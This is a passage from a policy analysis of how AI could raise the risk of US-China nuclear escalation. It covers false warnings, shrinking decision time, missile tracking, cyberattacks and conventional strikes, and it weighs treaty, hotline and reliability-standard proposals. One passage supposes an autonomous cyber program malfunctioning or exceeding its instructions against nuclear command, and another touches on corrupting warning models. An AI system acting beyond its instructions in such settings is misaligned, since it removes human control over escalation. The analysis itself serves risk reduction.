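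SIPRI expects shorter decision times to be most dangerous for states that can launch on warning. It expects less danger for states that store warheads apart from their launchers, because those states need longer to fire, regardless of what their leaders believe. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. His claim is hard to reconcile with estimates that few Chinese warheads are on missiles in peacetime.

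AI could also give leaders more time. If software confirmed an attack in two minutes instead of four, a president would gain two minutes to think. This would help only if the government let the president use those minutes. The government might instead plan to launch earlier, or retire a slower system that provides an independent check.

Neither promise covers this route, because neither sets a minimum time for a person to think.

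### Finding and destroying mobile missiles

A country that fears losing its nuclear forces may use them early, even if it has perfect information and plenty of time. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that AI's largest effect on global security will depend on whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. They think even a large lead in AI gives a country only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival that can still retaliate after an attack.

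Even if people make every decision, a nuclear crisis could escalate when one country has become better at finding its rival's mobile missiles. The rival's leaders may disperse the missiles, prepare to fire on the first warning of an attack, or fire first. When the other side sees these preparations, it has its own reason to attack quickly.

To disarm its rival, an attacker would have to find and track nearly all of the rival's launchers and hit them at about the same time, before they moved.

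Satellites with ordinary cameras can find a launcher only in daylight and when there is little cloud. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. They checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

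Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along its path into one picture, as detailed as one from a much larger antenna. A moving-target radar detects vehicles because their motion changes the frequency of the echo, so it loses a launcher that stops.

Watching a whole country this way used to be too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. It would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years, but could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra satellite costing about $1 billion.

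The Finnish company ICEYE now makes radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that the Budget Office's design could. On these rough figures, matching that design's coverage would take 100 small satellites, at a total of $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of surveying a given area has not fallen very far. But with so many satellites, one passes overhead much more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

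No staff of analysts could study all those images, so an attacker would need machine learning to pick out the launchers. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, doubt that this would work. Engineers have few pictures of launchers for training a model, and the model would have to distinguish launchers from many commercial trucks. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 200,000 large trucks, and a model recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 0.1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It would label 99 launchers and 200 trucks as launchers, leaving the attacker with about 300 targets.

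The defender can make this harder. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers worked on a mobile missile whose launch vehicle looked like an ordinary freight truck. A defender can also deploy decoys, jam radar, or broadcast false radio signals, and may hide its best countermeasures until a war. So an attacker could not be confident that a model that worked in peacetime would still work in a war.

Besides using satellites, an intelligence service could search for mobile missiles by following missile technicians. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points to cameras that read licence plates and fake phone masts that make mobile phones reveal their location, both of which police use to find criminals. But the intelligence service would need access to networks inside the other country, and crews can leave their phones behind.

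Keeping track of a launcher is harder than finding it once, because the area where it could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead destroys it by landing within three kilometres. Five minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 79 square kilometres, and the attacker would need at least three warheads to cover it. After 15 minutes, roughly the flight time of a submarine-launched missile, the attacker would need at least 25, and after 30 minutes at least 100. These numbers are invented and on the high side, because launchers mostly keep to roads and many would be parked. The attacker could instead send the launcher's new position to a missile in flight, but only if the attacker never lost sight of the launcher.

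### Why 95 per cent is not enough

The attacker's overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each step. If it finds 98 per cent of the launchers, keeps track of 98 per cent of those, and destroys 99 per cent of the ones it tracks, it destroys about 95 per cent of the total, leaving about five out of 100.

If the attacker destroys each of *N* launchers with probability *p*, then *N* × (1 − *p*) survive on average. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is *p*ᴺ.

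| Success rate per launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who destroys 99 of every 100 launchers will probably still face retaliation. A missile fired from a surviving launcher would also be hard to shoot down. According to the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile, as it climbed.

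In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because one model would probably identify all the launchers. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the model works perfectly and the attack destroys every launcher, and a 5 per cent chance that a new kind of camouflage defeats the model and all 100 survive. The average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker's chance of complete success is now 95 per cent, instead of almost zero if the attempts were independent, and a reckless leader might take that gamble.

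The calculation also leaves out most of a large nuclear power's arsenal. An attacker would have to destroy China's silos and submarines as well as its mobile missiles. SIPRI expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to remain survivable in the near term, with large and varied arsenals safer than small ones. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

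An attacker would have a much better chance of destroying the launchers if it struck before they left their bases. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites which cannot follow launchers continuously might still detect crews preparing to disperse them. A leader who saw this might think only a few hours remained to attack. China stores its warheads away from its missiles, which protects against an unauthorised launch. But a launcher cannot retaliate until its warhead arrives, so this practice would make those hours especially dangerous and could tempt an enemy to strike early.

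### Submarines and the fear of being found

Fetter and Sankaran explain why radar satellites are unlikely to find submarines by the waves they make on the surface, as some writers claim they could. A fast submarine close to the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar might detect in its most detailed mode. But in that mode the radar has to point at a small area, so its operators would already need to know where the submarine was. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine makes no detectable waves.

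A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could threaten U.S. missile submarines, as Su and colleagues describe. It proposed adding truck-mounted land-based missiles as insurance. Chinese scholars worry that AI will make truck-mounted missiles easy to find. Each side has doubts about the kind of force it knows best, which suggests that neither can be sure which forces will stay hidden.

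Such doubts can be dangerous even if the technology never works. A workshop report quoted by Government Executive (2018) argued that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. A country cannot test its rival's system, so in a crisis its leaders would have to guess how well it works. If they thought they would lose 95 of 100 launchers by waiting, the survival of the other five might not reassure them much.

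Neither promise covers the search itself. The U.S. wording would apply only if the president used the tracking data to decide on a nuclear strike, and even then it would not limit how good the tracking could become.

### Cyber operations

An intruder in a nuclear command network could be stealing information or preparing to block a launch order, and the victim's leaders may not be able to tell which. If they fear that a launch order will be blocked, they may think they have to use their weapons while they still can. Wehsener and colleagues call this "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure.

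AI could help attackers find weaknesses faster, and the victim's own AI systems would give them more targets. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* discusses AI-enabled attacks that destroy, disrupt or suppress part of an enemy's missile operations "left of launch", meaning before a missile leaves the ground. A country that knew its rival planned such attacks could reasonably interpret any intrusion as the start of one.

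An attacker could also cause escalation without meaning to affect nuclear forces. Some satellites carry messages for both conventional and nuclear forces. In an example from SIPRI, a state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and its rival responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The 2018 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review said Washington would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which analysts take to include cyberattacks.

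Wehsener and colleagues cite two past operations as evidence that protected networks are vulnerable. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges even though their computers had no outside connection, and the 2020 SolarWinds hack showed that attackers can get in through a contractor. But neither operation disabled a nuclear command system, and neither needed modern AI. Defenders can use AI too, and a country with several separate ways to send an order can still reach its forces if one fails.

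The Lima sentence does not cover cyber operations, and the U.S. wording covers only a small part of them. If a defensive AI program cut off an American launch centre, it would arguably be taking an action critical to executing the president's decision, so the U.S. wording would require a person to approve it. Neither text restricts an American attack on Chinese networks or a Chinese attack on American ones, which is why some experts have proposed a separate ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command.

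### Conventional attacks that hit nuclear forces

Specialists use the term entanglement for a country's use of the same equipment in conventional and nuclear missions. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both conventional and nuclear missiles. Entanglement means that a military can threaten its rival's nuclear forces without intending to. An AI system selecting targets in a conventional battle might misidentify a nuclear-armed Chinese DF-26 launcher as a conventional anti-ship weapon. If an officer approved the strike, China might interpret it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

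In recent wars, countries have attacked such targets with weapons that use AI. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that a strike near nuclear facilities during India's 2025 attack on Pakistan could have provoked nuclear retaliation.

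These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Ukraine meant to hit the bombers and India meant to hit the air base, so neither case shows an AI system choosing a nuclear target by mistake. Russia and Pakistan also refrained from using nuclear weapons, perhaps because they understood that the attackers were not trying to disarm them. Chinese leaders might not assume the same of the United States, which has a much larger nuclear arsenal and has plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces in a war.

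Neither promise covers this route, because both concern a country's decision to use its own nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but an officer can exercise that judgment without knowing what kind of warhead a launcher carries. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, if it exists, would come closer to covering this route because it concerns military operations in general. It would put a person in the process but would not specify which targets to avoid.

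### The case that AI makes a crisis safer

General Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command, said AI could automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up sharing with allies (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). If he is right, officers would recognise false alarms earlier and leaders would spend less of a short crisis waiting for facts.

The 2018 Tsinghua report also described a benefit of better reconnaissance, which can give distrustful rivals more credible information. Saalman writes that it also suggested using AI to help inspectors supervise nuclear facilities and verify disarmament. The report treated instability caused by AI as avoidable.

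Software that quickly predicted where missiles would land could have shortened the March 1980 alarm over four Soviet missiles. It might also have helped the Russian radar crews who tracked a Norwegian rocket in 1995.

These were questions of physics, which AI handles well. SIPRI points out that systems able to predict where a ballistic missile will land may fail when they have to infer thoughts and intentions. Petrov could not have learned from any sensor why the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The case for AI is therefore strongest in early warning and weakest in advising leaders on what the enemy is planning.

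The Tsinghua report expresses both hope and fear about better reconnaissance. A satellite image showing all of a country's launchers in their garrisons would reassure a rival that no attack was coming, but it would also show the rival where to aim. Whether such images calm a crisis depends on whether the observed country thinks its forces could survive an attack.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

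Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security. They worry about misplaced trust or distrust in AI, and about errors that spread through a complicated system before anyone notices. They also see no simple way to check whether a government keeps its promise. Wehsener, Philip Reiner and colleagues likewise see danger in corrupted data and compromised networks, which can mislead a person who has full authority. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient".

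Saltini and Pan want governments to estimate the chance of an accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations. An engineer starts with one fault, such as an AI system that invents threat data, and lists the safeguards that could stop it. The engineer then multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to get the chance that the fault leads to an accidental launch. They suggest a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years from all possible faults combined.

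To illustrate this method with invented numbers, suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year. An independent sensor exposes 99 per cent of these alarms, officers catch 99 per cent of the rest, and leaders decline to launch in 999 of every 1,000 cases that reach them. The risk of a launch on a false alarm is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 10 million a year. Now suppose the officers see only a summary written by AI and catch just half of the false alarms that reach them. The risk becomes 50 times higher, at one in 200,000 a year, even though there is a human in the loop in both cases.

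Supporters of AI could reply that better software would also reduce the number of false alarms. If it reduced them from one a year to one a decade, the risk would be one in 2 million, still five times the original risk. At one a century, the risk would be one in 20 million, half the original. AI makes the system safer only if it reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it increases the chance that people fail to recognize one. In this example, it would have to reduce false alarms by a factor of more than 50.

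In the same calculation, human control still reduces the risk, because removing the officers and leaders altogether would leave a one in 100 chance of disaster each year. The critics argue that a promise to keep people in the process gives little assurance that those people can do their jobs well. SIPRI similarly argues that decision-support software adds to the risk mainly by weakening the conditions people need to exercise judgement.

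### What could happen and how likely it is

None of these analysts can say how often the safeguards in a real system would fail. Saltini and Pan concede that discussion of how AI affects nuclear escalation is "largely speculative", because outsiders know little about nuclear systems and AI changes quickly. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Wehsener and colleagues describe most thinking about AI in nuclear command as abstract. SIPRI built a workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation around three scenarios. The participants were diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

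A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible and where someone could interrupt it, but it shows very little about how likely the sequence is. Detail can mislead, because each added step makes the sequence easier to picture but less probable. If a sequence has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, all five happen only about 3 per cent of the time. But a long crisis could give the same sequence many chances to begin, and several sequences could start at once. For instance, a conventional strike on a radar would also leave officers with worse warning data and less time.

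The table gives the evidence for each route to escalation and shows how far the two promises cover that route. The last two columns are more certain than the others because they depend only on the promises' wording.

| Route | Best evidence | Best doubt | Covered by the U.S. wording of 2022? | Covered by the Lima sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or manipulated warnings | Past false alarms; known ways to corrupt a model's data | Independent sensors; players in an exercise distrusted AI advice | Yes | Only if "control" includes the information leaders receive |
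| Less time to decide | Pakistan's 30 to 45 seconds in 2025 | The missile's speed and the short distance explain it; AI could also save time | No | No |
| Tracking of missiles and submarines | Cheaper radar satellites; worry in both countries | Decoys and hiding; even 95% success leaves survivors | Only when tracking data inform a nuclear decision | No |
| Cyber operations | Stuxnet and SolarWinds | Neither disabled nuclear command | Only for AI defences inside the U.S. system | No |
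| Conventional attacks on nuclear forces by mistake | Strikes on Russian radars and bombers, and near Pakistan's command centres | The attackers chose those targets, and no nuclear response followed | No | No |

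## Why no binding agreement exists and what one could cover

A treaty could in principle close some of the gaps that the two promises leave. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) reports that American and Chinese officials had an early chance to start on one in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command. Distrust alone does not explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Each government might expect the other to cheat in secret, but one that wants to be believed can open its bases to inspectors.

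### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms control because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also find out how well it is defended and what else it holds. They must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, their government may do better by using the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping to the agreement.

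Some invented numbers show how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose a government gains 4 if it cheats without getting caught and loses 6 if its rival catches it. Cheating pays unless the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent. Satellites and spies alone provide a 20 per cent chance. Inspectors could raise this to 30 per cent, but beyond that they would learn so much about the country's defences that it would be safer without an agreement. Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would therefore reveal too much, so the two sides cannot agree, even though both would like to avoid the cost of an arms race.

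An agreement needs no inspections if a rival can detect cheating from outside often enough to deter it. Otherwise, it needs inspections that make detection likely enough to deter cheating but are still safe for the inspected country to allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspectors could look at everything.

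They test this on several negotiations, which make a useful comparison with nuclear command software (the last row applies their argument to it):

| What governments tried to limit | Could a rival see it from outside? | What inspections would have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, shipyards took years to build them in the open | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
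| Military aircraft, same period | No, factories could switch from civilian aircraft | Among other things, how low Britain's stocks had fallen | No treaty |
| Missiles in silos, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Treaty without inspections |
| Medium-range mobile missiles, 1987 | No | Secrets about other missiles, until negotiators narrowed the inspections | Treaty with inspections |
| AI in nuclear command | No | Weaknesses in warning and launch systems | No treaty |

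The INF Treaty on mobile missiles is the hopeful precedent. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. Negotiators eventually settled for access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating was still possible, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

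A state that obstructs inspectors to protect other secrets can be wrongly suspected of hiding weapons, as Iraq was. Its Special Security Office hid the country's weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors could not study how the office had hidden weapons without learning how it protected him. Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended its programmes, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding weapons. American officials could easily make the same mistake if China refused to let foreign engineers examine its warning software.

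### What inspectors would find in nuclear command

A technician can replace the software on a warning computer in an afternoon and restore the old version before inspectors arrive, whereas a battleship took years to build. Clusters of thousands of advanced chips are easier to watch because they need power and cooling. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as promising for monitoring, although the same cluster may do both civilian and military work. But a trained filter for satellite data could run on computers that a warning centre already has.

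To judge whether officers control such a filter, an inspector would want to know which signals it discards and what level of confidence triggers an alert. An attacker would want the same information to disguise a missile launch as a forest fire. The software that carries launch orders is even more sensitive, because a flaw in it might let an enemy block an order or forge one. China would risk more than the United States by revealing such flaws, since it has fewer weapons to fall back on.

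Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that can make monitoring easier to accept, but none of them helps much here:

- A neutral body could inspect and report only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.
- Better sensors could make inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for missile silos, but no satellite can photograph a line of code.
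- Open societies are easier to monitor from outside. China is much more closed than the United States, so Washington would need inspections more, and Beijing would have more to lose from them.

Engineers may be able to narrow an inspection, as the INF negotiators did. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) proposes dividing a weapon's software into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The inspectors assume that AI runs everything they cannot see, then trace every command that can reach the part they care about, such as the trigger. If all of those commands come from a person, it does not matter what the secret parts contain. To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the code that changes if anyone alters the code.

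Mittelsteadt proposed this method with drones in mind, but it would also suit a missile launch centre. Inspectors could confirm that a missile fires only after two officers turn their keys, without seeing anything in the warning system. They would still have to see some very sensitive equipment, and they could not rule out a second launch channel elsewhere, such as the rockets that carry launch orders in Russia's Perimeter system. The method would also be of little use for early warning, because the AI would be in the part of the system that no government would let inspectors examine.

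Inspections do not have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought it enough to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The less a country gains by cheating, the less closely its rival has to watch. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases where countries would not want the weapon anyway, because no agreement is needed. Automated launch is close to that case for the United States and China, as long as neither expects to lose its leaders in a surprise attack. Software that advises leaders or searches for missiles is much more tempting and just as hard to detect. The two governments could therefore sign a treaty on automated launch most easily, but it is also what they are least likely to pursue without one.

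### Why states wait

Governments might avoid the inspection problem by agreeing to limits before anyone has built the system, but they rarely do. Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that governments keep new technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, which also prevents each side from knowing how far the other has got. By the time the leader learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is in a race it cannot win. Advance limits appeal only to a government that suspects early on that its lead will be short.

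Canfil supports this with a formal model, data on such agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. States did restrict both by treaty in the 1970s, so early limits are possible. He returned to the subject in "The Opacity Trap" (2026), an article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

His argument fits the American position well. Officials who believe that the United States is ahead in AI have little reason to give up options in nuclear command, and Chinese secrecy makes it hard for them to tell how long the lead will last. The argument fits the Chinese position less well, because a country that thinks it is behind should welcome limits on the leader. China has asked for a ban on using AI-enabled systems against nuclear forces, which would restrain the United States more than China.

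### Unequal arsenals, an expired treaty and little trust

Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the number of American or Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the treaty was not extended or replaced mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry that the U.S. arsenal might be too small now that China is expanding its own. Kimball warned in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), that the United States and Russia could now increase their arsenals for the first time in decades.

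The expiry of New START makes an agreement on AI harder, even though China was never a party to the treaty. An American president who is considering more warheads because of China is unlikely to offer China limits on the system that commands those warheads. Beijing sees two much larger arsenals without a cap and an American plan for a national missile defence, Golden Dome, so it has more reason than before to keep the details of its own forces secret. Three large nuclear powers also cannot easily copy a form of arms control designed by two roughly equal ones.

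Talks on nuclear weapons also tend to become tied to other disputes. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) reports that Beijing set preconditions for progress, including American concessions on Taiwan. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for two years after the Geneva meeting. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

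Some Americans oppose such agreements on principle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research institute, complains that when an opponent breaks an agreement, Washington is reluctant to act and keeps observing the agreement's "spirit" long after the opponent has stopped. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that both countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. That is a serious objection to limits on military AI in general, but a much weaker one to a ban on automated launch, since neither military is known to want automated launch.

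### The case for trying now

Perry World House thinks the speed of technological change and governments' wish to keep their options open are real obstacles to an agreement, but often exaggerated. A new model may appear every few months, but a military has to train people on it, change its doctrine and rebuild its routines before the model makes much difference. An agreement signed now would therefore govern "capabilities that remain in flux for years rather than months". Perry World House also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies have already published some of their standards and testing methods, and negotiators could refer to those without revealing secrets.

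The American nuclear command system is modernising slowly, which supports the point about pace, but parts of the organisation may be moving faster. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, quoted by Kimball, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. He did not say that they were part of the warning system.

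Slow adoption would give negotiators time, but it would not help inspectors, because once a warning centre's staff have learned to work with AI, its engineers can still change the model overnight. Slow adoption also makes Canfil's problem harder to notice, because neither government feels much urgency while the other seems to be doing little.

Perry World House also thinks AI may offer an easier way into nuclear talks than older subjects do. This is plausible because a promise about who gives the launch order applies equally to large and small arsenals, whereas any limit on warheads has to account for the United States having several times as many as China. Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima sentence when they had no prospect of agreeing on warhead numbers. But an easy first step may not lead to harder ones, and nothing comparable has followed in the two years since.

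### A shared definition of human control

The most modest proposals keep the wording of the Lima sentence and try to clarify what it means. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words for very different degrees of automation. He published this and other proposals in September 2026, alongside proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang and Sisson both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

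Different definitions of "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) complicate an agreement. Su and colleagues point out that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making. If both governments promised to keep humans in control of NC3, the American promise would cover much more.

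The unofficial dialogue has practice at defining terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a Munich meeting where the two teams discussed the first six terms for a glossary, including autonomy and automation. China Daily reports that they published the glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the experts also wanted to understand why each side defines a term as it does.

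Unlike a glossary, a definition of human control that sets conditions could prohibit a good deal. For instance, it might say that people are in control only if an officer can look at the original sensor data, no strike goes ahead merely because nobody objected, and no leader can approve a launch before an attack begins. These conditions would rule out a filter that hides its raw data and a machine with advance orders to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements of this kind, which would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

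Outsiders could not see whether warning officers followed the published definition. The Pentagon might object because it prefers "judgment" to "control" and has kept the phrase "critical actions" undefined. Governments may also have accepted the Lima sentence partly because it was vague, and if so, trying to define it could reopen the argument. Even a failed attempt would show each side which uses of AI the other refuses to rule out.

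### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Sisson proposes that only humans be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would draw a similar red line against AI that attacks nuclear command systems by itself, and another against AI that decides independently to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. Both argue that an autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua likewise argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two countries should define and recognise each other's red lines.

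This goes further than the Lima sentence because it limits what a country may do to its rival's forces. But it would still allow a cyberattack on nuclear command if a person ordered it. The victim's leaders would have the same reason to fear that they were about to lose control of their weapons, whoever ordered it. A ban on all such attacks would be safer, but military planners would resist it more, because both countries may want the option of disabling an enemy's command system in a war.

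Compliance would be very hard to verify. The victim of an intrusion may eventually trace it to a country but cannot tell from the code whether a person or a program chose the target. A government could also claim that its software had acted alone when an officer had given the order. A program that enters a network to copy files can also look much like one preparing to shut it down. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban covers both, and neither country is likely to stop spying on the other's nuclear forces.

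Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Reuters reports that both are wary of measures that could slow their own technology. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline. In his scenario, one country's defensive AI program responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, an officer could report at once that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

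A hotline agreement doesn't prohibit anything, so it doesn't require inspectors. Each side can easily tell whether the other has installed the line and answers it. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies instead of limiting their development, and a hotline is a clear example.

The main doubt about the hotline is whether anyone would answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She explains that junior Chinese officers cannot talk to Americans until the top leadership decides on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An exchange between two automated systems could end within minutes. The hotline would work much better if both sides agreed in advance on a few standard messages that a duty officer could send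 without permission. Those messages would also have to reach the people monitoring early-warning systems. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch did not reach Russia's radar operators.

Washington announced a channel for AI incidents later in September 2026. If it connects diplomats or AI regulators, it will be too slow for the case Jiang describes. Even with a fast line, the recipient would have to decide whether to believe the caller, because an attacker would also claim that the incident was a mistake.

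### Standards of reliability

Saltini and Pan propose a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years, which each country could meet with whatever mix of people and software it liked. American nuclear power regulators, whose methods they borrow, once listed the safety features a reactor had to have. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulators relied more on calculating the likelihood of accidents. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, which is ten times the rate that Saltini and Pan would allow for accidental launches.

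A limit on accidents applies to both countries, even though they organise their forces very differently. A rule about launch crews, by contrast, might suit the United States but make no sense in China. The limit would also still apply as technology changes, because it does not refer to any particular kind of AI.

But nobody could tell from experience whether a country met the standard. If the true risk were one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the limit, there would still be a 99.5 per cent chance of 50 years without an accident. Regulators of power stations can study many reactors and send in inspectors. Each country has one nuclear command system, and its rival would see only a risk estimate that the country had calculated from secret data. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failings, which matter a great deal in a system that relies on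 people to catch errors. They also expect countries that feel weaker to accept more risk in exchange for speed.

The standard might therefore be more useful within each government than between the two. Engineers who have to estimate how often officers would miss a false alarm will at least have to run tests. The two countries could share their testing methods without sharing the results.

Saltini earlier proposed a stricter rule, a moratorium under which the five recognised nuclear powers would agree to keep high-risk AI models out of nuclear command. They would score each model for risk, and large language models would probably fail because they are opaque and unreliable. Compliance would be no easier to check than with other limits on software, since a summary on an officer's screen does not show what produced it. Strategic Command would probably object, as would McGuire, the former White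 House official, who thinks it would be a mistake to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether.

### National laws and a joint statement

A country can also act alone and hope its rival will follow. Guerra wants Congress to ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons, as the Markey-Lieu bill would have done, partly as a signal to China. The United States could do this without conceding anything on Taiwan. Compliance would be easier to see than with most of the other proposals, because American laws are public and Congress controls the Pentagon's budget. A secret programme to automate launches would require officials to break the law, and some might report it.

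A U.S. law would be a weak signal, because Beijing learns little when Washington outlaws something it did not intend to do. China could not easily send the same signal in return, because its legislature does not check the party leadership and no independent auditor examines its military. American sceptics could say that the United States had restricted itself and received nothing. The United States would give up little if the law covered only automated launch, but more if it also covered warning software.

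The five recognised nuclear powers could instead make a joint statement. Saltini and Pan suggest raising the subject with the group once Washington and Beijing have reached a preliminary agreement. The five issued a joint statement on nuclear war in January 2022. Saltini found that all of them stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, but she could not tell how far they agree on what it means.

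The main benefit of a joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states would be to put Russia on record. But Russia prefers to treat the subject as part of strategic stability as a whole, so it might hold out for concessions on other matters. To get Russia to sign, the others would probably have to accept wording close to the Lima sentence, which would not require it to change Perimeter. That wording would be weaker than what Britain and France have already promised. The statement would also leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Diplomatic conditions are poor too, since the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

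### A treaty or parallel promises

Supporters of a binding treaty worry that current commitments may not survive a change of leaders. A new American president can replace a posture review without asking Congress, and Xi's successor would not have personally made the commitment Xi made in Lima. A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and each government would then have lawyers and officials responsible for carrying it out. An officer ordered to automate a launch system could cite a legal obligation not to.

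Treaties are less permanent than this suggests. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019, both times by a president's decision. A change of leader can also make agreements more likely. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarised in CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement*, that when political upheaval makes the future uncertain, states that have relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring. If she is right, Washington and Beijing might want to put the Lima sentence into a treaty just when one of them is about to change leaders.

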